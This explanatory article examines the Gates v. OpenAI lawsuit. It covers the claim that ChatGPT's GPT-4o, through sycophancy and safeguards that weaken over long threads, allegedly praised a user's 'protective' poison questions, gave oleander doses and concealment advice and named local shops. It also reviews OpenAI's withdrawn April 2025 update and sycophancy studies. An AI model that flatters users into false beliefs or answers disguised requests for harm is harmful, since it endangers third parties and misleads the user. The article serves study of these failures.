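# Long ChatGPT conversations and sycophancy in the Gates v. OpenAI poisoning lawsuit

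## What the lawsuit claims, and how a long ChatGPT conversation works

*Gates v. OpenAI* is a lawsuit about whether ChatGPT contributed to an alleged poisoning. James Gates, of Charlotte, North Carolina, filed it in the California Superior Court in San Francisco on 5 November 2026, according to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill*. He is suing ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on nine causes of action (separate legal grounds), according to Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026). Gates alleges that in 2025, as the marriage broke down, ChatGPT fed his wife Cheryl's suspicions of him and then helped her plan to kill him. Cheryl Gates is not a defendant. Police arrested her on 10 October 2025 on charges that included attempted murder, according to the Charlotte-Mecklenburg Police Department's *CMS Employee Charged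 with Attempted Murder* (2025). Prosecutors dropped the case in April 2026, citing insufficient evidence, and her role remains an allegation. The causal claim to test is that ChatGPT gave help it should have refused because its underlying model agreed too readily with its user and its safeguards weakened as the conversations grew long.

ChatGPT has run on a succession of OpenAI models over the years. Gates blames GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired, as Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* notes. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024, according to Fortune (2025). It was ChatGPT's default model until the summer of 2025, and Insurance Journal (2025) reported that it drew criticism for being too agreeable and flattering.

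### How ChatGPT writes a reply

A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict how a piece of text continues. It writes in units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. To choose the next token, it computes a probability for each possible token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The text it can take into account is called its context window.

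One user message and the model's reply to it make a turn, and a saved ChatGPT conversation, which the user can leave and reopen later, is a thread. The model itself retains nothing from one turn to the next. Each time the user sends a message, the software gives the model the thread so far, or as much of it as fits, and the model continues from there. With *s* for the instructions that OpenAI places ahead of the conversation, *u* for the user's messages and *r* for the replies, the model draws its *n*th reply from the distribution

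P(rₙ | s, u₁, r₁, u₂, r₂, … , uₙ₋₁, rₙ₋₁, uₙ).

The model's earlier replies are part of the input it uses to generate the next one, so it is continuing a text that it partly wrote. After thirty turns, the model has written half the messages in the thread and often well over half the words, since chatbots tend to write longer messages than their users do.

If twenty of those replies have treated a user's husband as a liar, the most likely continuation is probably another reply that does the same. The same mechanism can also make a cautious reply more likely if the model has already urged caution twice. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, don't change during the conversation. If the model refuses a request early in a thread and grants it later, the cause must be the accumulated text, randomness in how the model picks tokens, or something OpenAI changed in the meantime.

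### Three meanings of "long conversation"

A "long ChatGPT conversation" can mean a single thread with many messages, such as two hundred in one evening. The model receives the whole thread until it exceeds the context window. The software must then omit or condense some of the text, normally the oldest. This can remove a warning the model gave at the start, or the message in which the user first explained the situation.

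A long conversation can also be one thread that a user resumes over weeks. The text the model receives is much like that of a single long evening, because a gap of ten days leaves little trace unless the user mentions it. But the user has had ten more days of married life, and comes back with new grievances or a plan. OpenAI may also have changed the model during the gap. It updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then withdrew the update. A thread that ran through that spring may contain replies from more than one version of GPT-4o, which makes it hard to reproduce.

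A conversation can also be long only in the sense that the user has returned to one subject in many separate threads. In early ChatGPT, every new thread began blank, so these threads would hardly have counted as one conversation. A feature that OpenAI calls memory now carries information from earlier threads into new ones.

OpenAI added memory to ChatGPT in stages, according to its post *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), which it kept updating. It began testing the feature in February 2024, and by September both free and paying users had "saved memories", a list of notes on particular facts. On 10 April 2025, it announced that ChatGPT would also draw on all of a user's past conversations. This was for subscribers to the paid Plus and Pro plans, although TechRadar's *OpenAI just upgraded memory for ChatGPT* reported that Pro users were getting it first. Free users began to receive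 a lighter version on 3 June 2025, which gave what OpenAI called short-term continuity.

Saved memories had depended on strong cues, typically an instruction to remember something. OpenAI's later post *Dreaming* explained that from April 2025 a background process picked out material from the chat history without being asked. The software developer Simon Willison described how this appeared to work in *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (2025), drawing on an investigation by Johann Rehberger. ChatGPT appeared to keep a detailed summary of the user's past conversations and insert it into the context window at the start of each new thread. In the formula above, *s* now included a profile of the user.

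Willison noticed the effect when he asked for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume and ChatGPT added a sign for Half Moon Bay, the town where he lives, which he had not mentioned in that thread. When he got ChatGPT to print the summary, it had sections on how he liked the model to respond and on the topics he had raised. It also listed his "average conversation depth" as 2.5. If that figure counts turns, ChatGPT can build a detailed profile of a user from threads that average only two or three turns.

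Still, many short threads joined by memory are not equivalent to one long thread of the same total length, because the model gets a summary of the earlier exchanges without most of their wording. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page describing the feature as it stood in late 2026, states that memory does not retain every detail and that ChatGPT does not search a user's history for every response. The omissions could matter a good deal if, for example, a summary kept a user's fear that her husband is hiding money but left out the reply suggesting an innocent explanation. OpenAI also warned in 2024 that deleting a chat does not erase the memories ChatGPT has saved from it.

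Only the chat logs and account settings can show which of these patterns fits the Gates case. The limited public information suggests that his wife used several threads. Gates alleges that she had long used ChatGPT for work and household questions before she asked it about her marriage, and that he found a handwritten note that said "clear all convos", in the plural. Neither detail shows how long any single thread was. The type of account also matters, because the illness he attributes to poison came months before he found the note in September 2025. On a free account, only saved memories would have connected threads from before June 2025.

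### Training to refuse and training to please

A model trained only to predict text will continue almost anything, including a request for help with a crime, so developers train it further. In refusal training, they pair dangerous requests with refusals, which are replies that decline to give the help asked for, and adjust the model's weights to make such replies more likely. A good refusal may also offer something safer, such as the number of a crisis line. Developers also need to include harmless requests in the examples, or the model will learn to refuse a gardener's question about weedkiller.

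Preference training, in outline, works by comparison. People look at two replies to the same message and choose the one they prefer. From many such choices the developers train a second model to give each reply a score, *R*, so that the probability of a person preferring reply A to reply B comes out as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))).

Two replies with equal scores would split the vote evenly, and a reply that scores two points higher would win about 88 per cent of the time. The developers then use the score as a reward signal, adjusting the chatbot so that replies with high scores become more likely, usually with a penalty that stops it from drifting too far from where it started.

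This has made chatbots far more useful, because people generally prefer clear and correct replies. But people also like to hear that they are right, so a score shaped by their preferences will tend to reward agreement as well as accuracy. The two are hard to separate when the person judging does not know the truth. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports that Gates accuses OpenAI of putting engagement, meaning how much people use the product, ahead of safety. That accusation is about the company's motives, but the tendency to reward agreement could arise without them.

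Users usually don't want a refusal, so the two kinds of training can conflict. The conflict hardly matters when a request is blatantly dangerous, because developers can attach a heavy penalty to helping. Questions with both innocent and dangerous uses are harder. For example, a parent or a poisoner might ask which garden plants are poisonous. The model has to infer the user's purpose from the text it is given, most of which is the user's own account of the situation.

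Protective framing presents a question about a danger as a wish to guard against it. It takes advantage of this dependence, whether or not the user intends it to. Gates alleges that his wife asked about a poisonous plant this way, saying that he might feed it to her. A model that has already accepted a user's description of her husband as a threat can easily read her next question as innocent. Excessive agreement can thus lead the model to answer a question it would otherwise refuse, because it would still decline to help a poisoner but no longer classifies the request as coming from one.

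### What sycophancy means

Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user even when doing so makes its answers less accurate or harms the user's real interests. Social sycophancy concerns the user's conduct and self-image, as when a model takes the user's side in a quarrel.

In an invented example, a man writes to ChatGPT that he joked about his wife's cooking in front of friends, that she went to bed without speaking to him, and that he thinks she is being childish. A sycophantic reply would assure him that the joke was obviously affectionate and that her silence is manipulative. A better reply might acknowledge that the silence hurt, then point out that the joke may have humiliated her and suggest that he ask. If he gets the sycophantic reply and answers that she has always been manipulative, he is repeating a word the model used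 first. Both sides of the thread now contain it, and to disagree, the model would have to contradict itself as well as him.

Warmth and agreement are not sycophantic in themselves, since the man might have been right. One way to test for sycophancy is to have the wife describe the same evening to the same model in a new thread. If the reply is that her husband was cruel and she was right to go to bed, then the verdict in at least one of the two threads depended on who was asking. This check is useful because an outsider can run it without knowing what happened at dinner, and in most marital quarrels outsiders don't know what happened.

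### Agreement and length as separate causes

The explanation proposed for the Gates case combines the claim that ChatGPT was sycophantic with the claim that its safeguards weaken over long exchanges. Either could be true without the other. According to Daily Pioneer, Gates emphasizes ChatGPT's agreement, describing it as an "echo chamber and amplifier" of his wife's mistrust. The newspaper's account does not mention the length of the exchanges. OpenAI conceded in connection with a different lawsuit that safeguards weaken over long exchanges.

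Long-conversation degradation is a fall in the reliability of a model's safety behaviour as a single thread grows. It can happen without sycophancy. Even a curt and argumentative model could refuse dangerous requests reliably at turn 5 and fail at turn 200, perhaps because OpenAI's instructions had become a tiny fraction of the text it was processing. Sycophancy, in turn, doesn't require a long thread, since a model could give dangerous help in its first reply if the user supplied a sympathetic enough story. If the exchanges with Cheryl Gates consisted of many short threads with memory between them, evidence about degradation would bear on her case only indirectly.

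In principle, an experimenter could separate the effects of length and sycophancy by putting the same dangerous question to the same model in different settings. If the model answers in a fresh thread, the failure doesn't require a long conversation. If it refuses there but answers at the end of a long thread about recipes and homework, length alone can cause the failure. If it answers only after a long thread in which it has been agreeing that the husband is dangerous, either both causes contribute or only the thread's content matters. Testing a short thread with the same agreement would show which.

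Repeated attempts complicate any such comparison. Because a model picks its tokens partly by chance, it can refuse a request once and answer the same request another time. Suppose each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of getting past a safeguard, and that chance never rises. Someone who tries a hundred times has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through at least once. In the log, the failure would probably appear deep into a long history of use and look just like a safeguard wearing out. To tell whether the safeguard had weakened or had failed by chance, an investigator would need a record of every earlier attempt, including those the model refused.

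## The Gates case: police record, dropped charges and complaint

Press accounts of the Gates case draw on police papers from October 2025, the prosecutors' decision to drop the charges in April 2026, and the complaint (the document that opens a civil lawsuit) that James Gates filed in November 2026. These sources deserve different amounts of trust. A police officer swore to the facts behind the arrest warrant, and a magistrate judged them sufficient for an arrest. Gates filed the complaint to win damages from OpenAI, and no court has yet tested its claims. Nearly everything the press has reported about ChatGPT's replies comes from the complaint.

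### The illness and the note

Gates says he fell ill in July 2025. V101.1's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026), a radio station's article tagged as AI-assisted, reports that he became severely ill that month after drinking sodas and energy drinks at home. The complaint, as Daily Pioneer quotes it, lists heart trouble, jitteriness, stomach pain, weakness and "confusion so profound he could not form coherent text messages".

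His earlier account to a television reporter was milder. On the day his wife was arrested for attempted murder, he said that the drink had tasted funny and he had stopped after a sip, according to WSOC-TV's *Documents reveal CMS employee's alleged plot to kill ex-husband* (CMS is Charlotte-Mecklenburg Schools, where Cheryl Gates worked). That account and the complaint may describe different drinks. He also said that over several months his drinks had tasted odd and he had often fallen ill, according to WSOC-TV's *Domestic violence expert says CMS employee poisoning case reveals critical warning signs*. He did not seek medical treatment, so no doctor examined him at the time.

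In September 2025 Gates found a handwritten note, which he attributes to his wife. It listed substances and planned doses, some marked "lethal", under the instructions "clear all convos" and "log out of chat GPT", according to Daily Pioneer's account of the complaint. The note links the alleged plan to ChatGPT independently of the chat logs. If anyone did clear the conversations, some material evidently survived, since investigators later cited ChatGPT among their sources and Gates attached screenshots to his complaint.

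Accounts differ on when he became suspicious. Daily Pioneer reported that he began to suspect his wife after finding the note, while V101.1 reported that he suspected foul play as early as July. If the note first alarmed him, that would explain why he had kept no drink for testing and seen no doctor. Those omissions are harder to explain if he was already suspicious in July, although people often hesitate to believe that a spouse would poison them.

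The police case number may help date his first report. It begins with 20250901 and 1614, which look like a date and a time. If they are, police opened the case on the afternoon of 1 September. Gates would then have either found the note that day or gone to the police before finding it.

### Two arrests in four days

Police first arrested Cheryl Gates on 7 October 2025 on charges of stalking and damage to property, then released her, according to CBS News' *North Carolina school therapist accused of trying to poison husband's energy drink*, which cited the local station WBTV. They alleged that she had put a tracking device on her husband's vehicle on 28 September and had broken one of his windows. They accused her in the stalking warrant of harassing him "on more than one occasion", according to Law&Crime's *School therapist tried poisoning her ex after placing 'tracking device'*.

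Police arrested her again on 10 October for attempted murder and contaminating a drink. The Charlotte-Mecklenburg Police Department listed all four charges in its public statement that day. The court denied her bond and set her next appearance for 30 October. Her lawyer told WSOC-TV that he was still learning the case and urged the public to keep an open mind.

The second arrest was based on the Charlotte-Mecklenburg Police Department's *Warrant for Arrest* (2025), which a magistrate issued on 8 October. Police accused her on two counts, both dated "on or about" 8 July 2025. The first was attempting to murder James Gates, and the second was putting prescription medications in his Celsius energy drink with the intention of "causing a black out condition or incapacitation".

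The second count therefore describes a plan to make him unconscious or helpless. Prosecutors would have needed other evidence, perhaps from the note or her ChatGPT history, to show that she meant to kill him. The magistrate had to find only probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe she had committed the crimes. A conviction would have required proof beyond reasonable doubt.

According to an officer's sworn affidavit, reported in NTD's *Woman Accused of Using ChatGPT to Research Poisoning Husband* (2025), she used ChatGPT from 8 July to 29 September to research combinations of drugs that could kill or incapacitate. The officer also listed research into oleander, a poisonous garden shrub, and two other poisons. Citing email, ChatGPT, Meta messages and Apple records, the officer alleged that she had researched her plan, made purchases for it and tried to carry it out.

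Police took syringes, a capsule-filling kit, medical droppers, scales and medications from her workspace at the residence. Many of these items have ordinary uses. The reports mention no laboratory result connecting any of them to a drink, and The Independent's *North Carolina woman accused of using ChatGPT to research deadly drugs* noted that it was unclear which drugs were used in the alleged poisoning.

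As reported, the affidavit describes what she allegedly asked ChatGPT but not how it answered. A user whose questions about poisons were all refused would still have used ChatGPT "to research" poisons. The affidavit is therefore evidence that she consulted ChatGPT about poisons, while the claim that ChatGPT helped her rests on the complaint and its screenshots.

### Conflicting dates

In the warrant, police dated the alleged poisoning "on or about" 8 July, but according to the affidavit, James Gates reported being incapacitated on 12 July and 18 August. Court TV's *School therapist accused of poisoning husband's energy drink* (2025) gives the same two dates for his allegation. "On or about" might cover 12 July, but hardly 18 August. The warrant has no separate count for August, so police charged only one poisoning although he alleged at least two.

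The difference of a few days in July matters to the claim against OpenAI because the affidavit also gives 8 July as the first day of the alleged research. If someone drugged a drink that day, ChatGPT's answers about drugs could have contributed only if they came in the hours before. The answers would have had four days to influence a poisoning on 12 July, and almost six weeks to influence one on 18 August. Time-stamped chat logs would show which answers came before which illness.

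We Got This Covered, an entertainment site, cited court documents in reporting that the research began much earlier, in late 2024. The July date is better supported, because both NTD and Court TV took it from the affidavit. The two dates could also refer to different things, if she began discussing her marriage or her fears months before she asked about drugs.

The starting date matters because the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 falls between the two dates. If the poison questions began in July, that update did not generate the replies to them, although it could have generated replies to earlier messages about the marriage. By July, ChatGPT's memory could also have carried some of those messages into new threads.

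Reports also conflict on when the couple separated. According to WSOC-TV, they married in 2015 and separated in August 2025. Fox News reported that they lived apart at the time of the alleged poisoning. The Independent, citing the affidavit, also reported that they lived in separate homes, but that may describe October, when police were making the arrests. An August separation fits better with Gates's account of falling ill in July from drinks at home. If the couple had already been living apart, investigators would have had to explain how his wife got access to his drinks.

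By October the two were in a custody dispute over their children, aged nine and six, and each had accused the other of domestic violence. According to NTD, Gates applied for custody on 8 October, the day after his wife's first arrest and the same day the magistrate issued the attempted murder warrant. If Gates believed his wife had tried to poison him, he had an obvious reason to apply at once. But each parent's account of the other could now affect who got the children, which is a reason for caution about both accounts.

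Her accusation also complicates the claim of sycophancy. Gates alleges that ChatGPT fuelled delusions that he was abusive, according to Law360. "Delusions" is his side's word, and the published accounts mention no psychiatric diagnosis and no court ruling on either spouse's claims of violence. Some of the chatbot's sympathy may have been reasonable if her fears had some basis, but if they were unfounded, a chatbot that endorsed them was helping her lose touch with reality. Helping her plan a poisoning would be unjustified in either case.

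### Why prosecutors dropped the case

Prosecutors dismissed the attempted murder and contamination charges in April 2026 for insufficient evidence, according to state court filings that Daily Pioneer cites. V101.1 adds that prosecutors could not prove an "overt act" and that investigators lacked preserved physical evidence and medical documentation. The V101.1 article is AI-assisted and a weak source for this, but its explanation fits the affidavit, which records that Gates had sought no treatment.

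In the law of attempt, an overt act is a step beyond preparing for a crime and towards committing it. Reading about poisons and buying equipment would usually count as preparation. Putting a drug in someone's drink would be an overt act, but to prove it, prosecutors would normally want the drink, a blood or urine sample, or a witness. Even complete and incriminating ChatGPT conversations would not have shown what was in the can.

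According to the affidavit, Gates provided evidence of a "foreign-controlled substance" in his drink on 12 July and 18 August. The reports don't specify what the evidence was, and it could have been a photograph, a home drug test or only his own account. Even with this evidence, prosecutors were not willing to take the case to trial.

Prosecutors can generally bring charges again if they find better evidence, because the dismissal is not an acquittal. The reported weakness in the case was the lack of proof that anyone had put anything in a drink, so the dismissal doesn't establish that the conversations were harmless. But the poisoning remains unproven, and Gates will face the same lack of evidence when he tries to show in the civil case that ChatGPT's replies led to an injury.

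V101.1 reported that no criminal charges were pending against her in November 2026, so the stalking and property charges must have ended too, but it did not explain how. The district attorney's office declined to comment when the lawsuit became public, and a lawyer for Cheryl Gates did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

### From household questions to an alleged plan

In his complaint (San Francisco court case no. CGC-26-641965), Gates alleges that ChatGPT "encouraged, planned and helped to execute and conceal" an attempt on his life over several months. He says his wife, a pediatric occupational therapist, at first asked it about her work, the household and parenting, and gradually began to confide in it about her frustration with the marriage.

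Gates alleges that his wife then came to believe he was spying on her and planned to leave her and the children with nothing, and that ChatGPT reinforced both beliefs. V101.1 describes him as a cybersecurity professional. If she mentioned his job, her fear of spying would have sounded more plausible, whether or not it was true, and ChatGPT had no way to check. It could have pointed out that it had only her side of the story, or asked what she had seen that made her think so.

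She then asked whether oleander was poisonous, saying that her husband might feed her the leaves without her noticing. Screenshots filed with the complaint reportedly show ChatGPT explaining how much could be fatal and how someone might hide it. When she asked whether oleander would show up in an autopsy, ChatGPT called this "a critical question" and told her she was asking "for exactly the right reason".

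This is the only reply that Daily Pioneer quotes word for word, and it is a clear example of social sycophancy. ChatGPT took her protective framing at face value and praised her motive, though its only evidence was what she had typed. The question also fits poorly with self-protection. Someone who fears that her husband is poisoning her food needs to know which symptoms to look for, where to get medical help and how to reach the police. An autopsy would come too late to protect her. She might want to know whether a killer would be caught, but a murderer would want to know that too, so the question should have raised doubts about her purpose.

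A single sentence can't show that ChatGPT behaved this way for months. The quoted exchange is also about oleander, a plant, while police accused her of using prescription medications. Even if the quotes are accurate, they don't show how ChatGPT could have contributed to an illness that Gates attributes to something other than oleander. The conversations about drugs matter more for that question, but the news accounts describe them without quoting ChatGPT's replies.

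Gates alleges that in the later conversations ChatGPT drew up what Law360 quotes as a "personalized plan" to help his wife kill him and get away with it. According to V101.1's summary, the alleged help included calculating doses, suggesting ways to conceal the act and naming shops in Charlotte that sold dangerous substances.

Self-protection does not easily explain requests like these, because a woman who is afraid of being poisoned has no need to buy poison. Perhaps she changed her story, or told ChatGPT outright that she wanted to harm him, and it went along. Or she may have asked about doses, shops and detection separately, with an innocent explanation each time, so that the plan became visible only when the answers were read together. In the first case, ChatGPT helped with a stated intention to harm, which it should have refused to do in a thread of any length. In the second, it failed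 to connect the questions, and whether it could have done so depends partly on whether they were all in one thread.

The reports don't settle this, because they give no dates for the stages of the story, no count of her conversations and no length for any thread. The order of events in the complaint is consistent with a safeguard that weakened as the exchanges grew longer, but also with a user whose intentions changed while ChatGPT answered much as it would have on the first day.

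Neither Daily Pioneer nor V101.1 mentions a refusal or a warning in the screenshots. This is weak evidence that ChatGPT never gave one, because a plaintiff chooses which exchanges to attach to his complaint and a newspaper picks a few of those to quote. The reports refer to screenshots and cited chat logs but don't indicate that the complete threads are public.

A refusal in the missing text could help either side. If ChatGPT refused the drug questions in July and answered them in September, Gates could cite the change as evidence that its safeguards weakened over time. OpenAI could use the refusal to argue that the safeguards had worked and that a determined user had found a way around them.

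### OpenAI's response

When the suit became public, OpenAI called safety a top priority. "We banned this user and have provided information to law enforcement," a spokesperson said. V101.1 also reported that the company said it had expanded crisis resources and strengthened ChatGPT's safety features. In the reported response, OpenAI neither disputed the quoted replies nor confirmed that they were genuine and complete.

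The reported statement does not include a date for the ban. If OpenAI banned the account before the police investigation began, it had presumably detected something alarming through its own monitoring. A ban after the arrest would mean only that the company had reacted to the news. OpenAI did not respond to NTD's questions in October 2025. According to V101.1, Gates alerted the police when he brought them the note.

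OpenAI may well contest the case on broader grounds. In other pending lawsuits, according to Daily Pioneer, OpenAI and other chatbot makers have argued that a chatbot's output is protected speech that product liability law doesn't cover. They have also denied direct responsibility for users' crimes. The number of such suits is growing. Tom's Guide described the Gates case as the tenth homicide that ChatGPT has been accused of abetting in less than two years, but James Gates is alive.

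He is seeking unspecified damages for physical, emotional and financial harm. Reports from the first days after he filed describe the suit as pending and mention no formal answer from OpenAI in court.

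## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

Gates blames GPT-4o for the replies his wife allegedly received, and OpenAI has admitted that one version of GPT-4o was too agreeable. The company released that version in late April 2025, withdrew it within days and published two explanations. Police say the questions about drugs began in July, well after the withdrawal. The episode still matters to his claim because OpenAI had to explain how it trained and tested GPT-4o, and because the version it restored also had problems.

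### One name, many versions

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 in *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), describing a model that could take in and produce text, sound and images. OpenAI kept the name while changing the model, and by May 2025 it had released five major updates aimed at the model's personality and helpfulness, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of its two explanations.

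OpenAI told users little about these changes. In August 2024, its *Model Release Notes* announced a version that users tended to prefer, but OpenAI admitted that it could not yet describe in detail how the replies differed. On 27 March 2025 it promised a "more intuitive, creative, and collaborative" model, and on 25 April, subtle changes that would make GPT-4o more proactive in guiding conversations.

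Users of the April version soon posted examples of extravagant praise. Fortune quoted a reply to a user who claimed to be God, in which ChatGPT called the claim "incredibly powerful". More worryingly, OpenAI wrote that the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. These behaviours would do the most damage in a conversation about a failing marriage.

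### What changed in training

When OpenAI trains a new version of a model, it scores the model's replies with several reward signals. These cover things such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI chooses how much weight to give each signal, and that choice affects how the trained model behaves.

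OpenAI combined several changes in the April version, including new ways of using feedback and memory and more recent training data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI came to believe that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI did not disclose what the primary signal measured or how much weight it gave to the user ratings.

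An invented example shows how a new signal can do this while the old one stays the same. A woman writes that her sister hasn't answered her messages for a week and must be punishing her. The model drafts two replies. The candid one says that the sister may be busy or ill and suggests calling her. The flattering one says that the woman is right to feel hurt and that silence is a form of control. The primary signal gives the candid reply 8 points and the flattering reply 5, while the signal based on user ratings gives them 4 and 9. If *k* is the weight on user ratings, the total scores are 8 + 4*k* for the candid reply and 5 + 9*k* for the flattering one.

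| Weight on user ratings (*k*) | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 5 | Candid |
| 0.3 | 9.2 | 7.7 | Candid |
| 0.6 | 10.4 | 10.4 | Neither |
| 1 | 12 | 14 | Flattering |

The candid reply scores 3 points higher on the primary signal in every row. Users rate the flattering reply 5 points higher, so it has the higher combined score once *k* exceeds 3/5.

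More generally, the preferred reply changes when *k* exceeds the primary signal's margin divided by the users' margin. The primary signal's margin will be large if the flattering reply contains an obvious error, such as a wrong date. It may be tiny if the subject is a family quarrel and the only evidence is one person's story. If the candid reply had scored only half a point higher on the primary signal, a weight just above 0.1 would have reversed the result. A modest change in training could therefore alter what a model tells people about their relatives while barely changing its answers about history or chemistry.

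A thumbs-up or thumbs-down also records only how a reply feels when the user reads it. The woman may be grateful for the flattering reply on Monday and regret acting on it by Friday, but her thumbs-up stays. OpenAI conceded in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published in April, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. As a result, the model's replies were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

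OpenAI blamed the combination of changes, in what it called an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) gave a simpler account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They reported that OpenAI teams examined the parts of the update and found that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Both accounts treat user approval as central, but they differ on whether it would have caused the trouble by itself. Outsiders can't check this without the training records.

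ChatGPT's memory feature may also have contributed. OpenAI had extended it to users' past conversations two weeks before the update. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### What the tests missed

OpenAI tested the new version in several ways before releasing it. The results of its offline evaluations, in which a model answers a fixed set of prompts, generally looked good. None of the tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not included their work in its process for approving releases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries pointed out that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

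OpenAI's safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. The tests for malicious use would not cover a model that encourages a user's sincere belief in a false story about her husband. They also would not cover a user who presents a dangerous question as self-defence, unless they included people who lie about their purpose.

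OpenAI then ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of people using the old one. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies people preferred, and patterns of use. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, people preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to return to it daily. But the test had the same weakness as the training, because both favored replies that users approved of.

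Staff who try out each model by talking to it, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", did notice something, but accounts of what they noticed differ. OpenAI said that some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but that they were more concerned about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found the version too eager to validate the user and to keep the conversation going. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

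That disagreement could matter in court, because if OpenAI's specialists had identified the problem by name, the company released the update knowing about it rather than misjudging a vague unease. The messages in the Slack channel would presumably show whether they had. OpenAI has already conceded that it chose the good test results over the testers' doubts and that "this was the wrong call".

### What OpenAI put back

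OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday, in response to complaints and internal data, it changed the system prompt, the instructions it places before every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The sycophantic version was in use for five days at most.

OpenAI restored the 27 March version, known inside the company as GG, and publicly described it as having more balanced behaviour. But Sam Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that GG was one of the versions he meant. OpenAI could have restored an earlier version, but it did not want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

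The rollback removed the most flattering version of GPT-4o and left in place one that OpenAI's chief executive had recently criticized for the same fault. After that, OpenAI's release notes list only one change to GPT-4o before its replacement in August, an adjustment on 12 May to its instructions for generating images. ChatGPT users therefore probably got GG, or something close to it, by default that summer. The notes are not conclusive, because OpenAI admitted in May that it had not announced every update prominently or described the changes fully.

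### GPT-4o against its successors

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety document for the model that replaced GPT-4o, gives the most direct comparison. OpenAI scored each model's replies to a fixed set of messages resembling real ChatGPT traffic, with lower scores for less sycophancy. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, and its direct replacement, the fast version of GPT-5, scored 0.052. A slower version that reasons before it answers scored 0.040. In an early trial with real users, sycophantic replies were less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among subscribers.

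These figures imply that, months after the rollback, GPT-4o was nearly three times as sycophantic as its replacement. They deserve some caution, because OpenAI had used a similar sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5, and a model usually does well on a measure that resembles its training. The trial with real users is better evidence, though OpenAI still decided what counted as sycophantic.

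An independent audit had similar findings. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Another AI model played a user drifting into conspiracy theories, mania or pseudoscience. For half of the conversations, research assistants pasted that model's messages by hand into the ordinary ChatGPT website, which researchers seldom do because it is so laborious. Two research assistants then graded every reply for good behaviour, such as pushing back, and for bad behaviour, such as flattery, escalation, harmful advice and treating a delusion as true.

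On the website, GPT-4o's score for bad behaviour was three times GPT-5's. But GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per turn and flattered the user more often than it pushed back.

The audit was small, and the two graders agreed only moderately. Its simulated users were not complaining about their spouses, and the researchers switched memory off by using temporary chats. They found that GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API, which software developers use, as on the website, although OpenAI described the two as matching. GPT-5's API version showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good in August 2025 and roughly the reverse in October, although its name had not changed. Anyone who tried to reconstruct the alleged Gates conversations through the API could therefore get replies quite unlike those ChatGPT would have given in 2025.

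GPT-4o looks less exceptional in a much broader comparison. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. Each message described a decision, such as how to invest or how much money to share with a stranger, and mentioned which way the user was leaning. The researchers counted the considerations for and against that leaning in each model's first reply. Every model gave more support than opposition. GPT-4o and the later GPT-5.2, which they used in their main experiment, were on average more sycophantic than 73.5 per cent of the others. Sycophancy showed no significant trend across models released since 2024.

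Conlon and Schwardmann measured something narrower than Kirgis and colleagues did. They looked at single replies about investments, which give a model little chance to escalate, and they counted arguments, which doesn't distinguish mild encouragement from telling a man he has discovered a new physics. The two results are compatible if nearly all chatbots tend to side with the user and GPT-4o's particular failing was how far it would go along with a false or frightening belief over many turns.

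*FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found that they were still often sycophantic by default. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight but also made them less warm. GPT-6-Astra failed the test's standard for warmth in 0.9 per cent of conversations without the instruction and 15.5 per cent with it, and the figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 5.5 to 41.8 per cent. OpenAI's emergency fix in April 2025 was an instruction of the same general kind. The company later acknowledged that such instructions have less effect than further training, so it trained GPT-5 directly against sycophancy.

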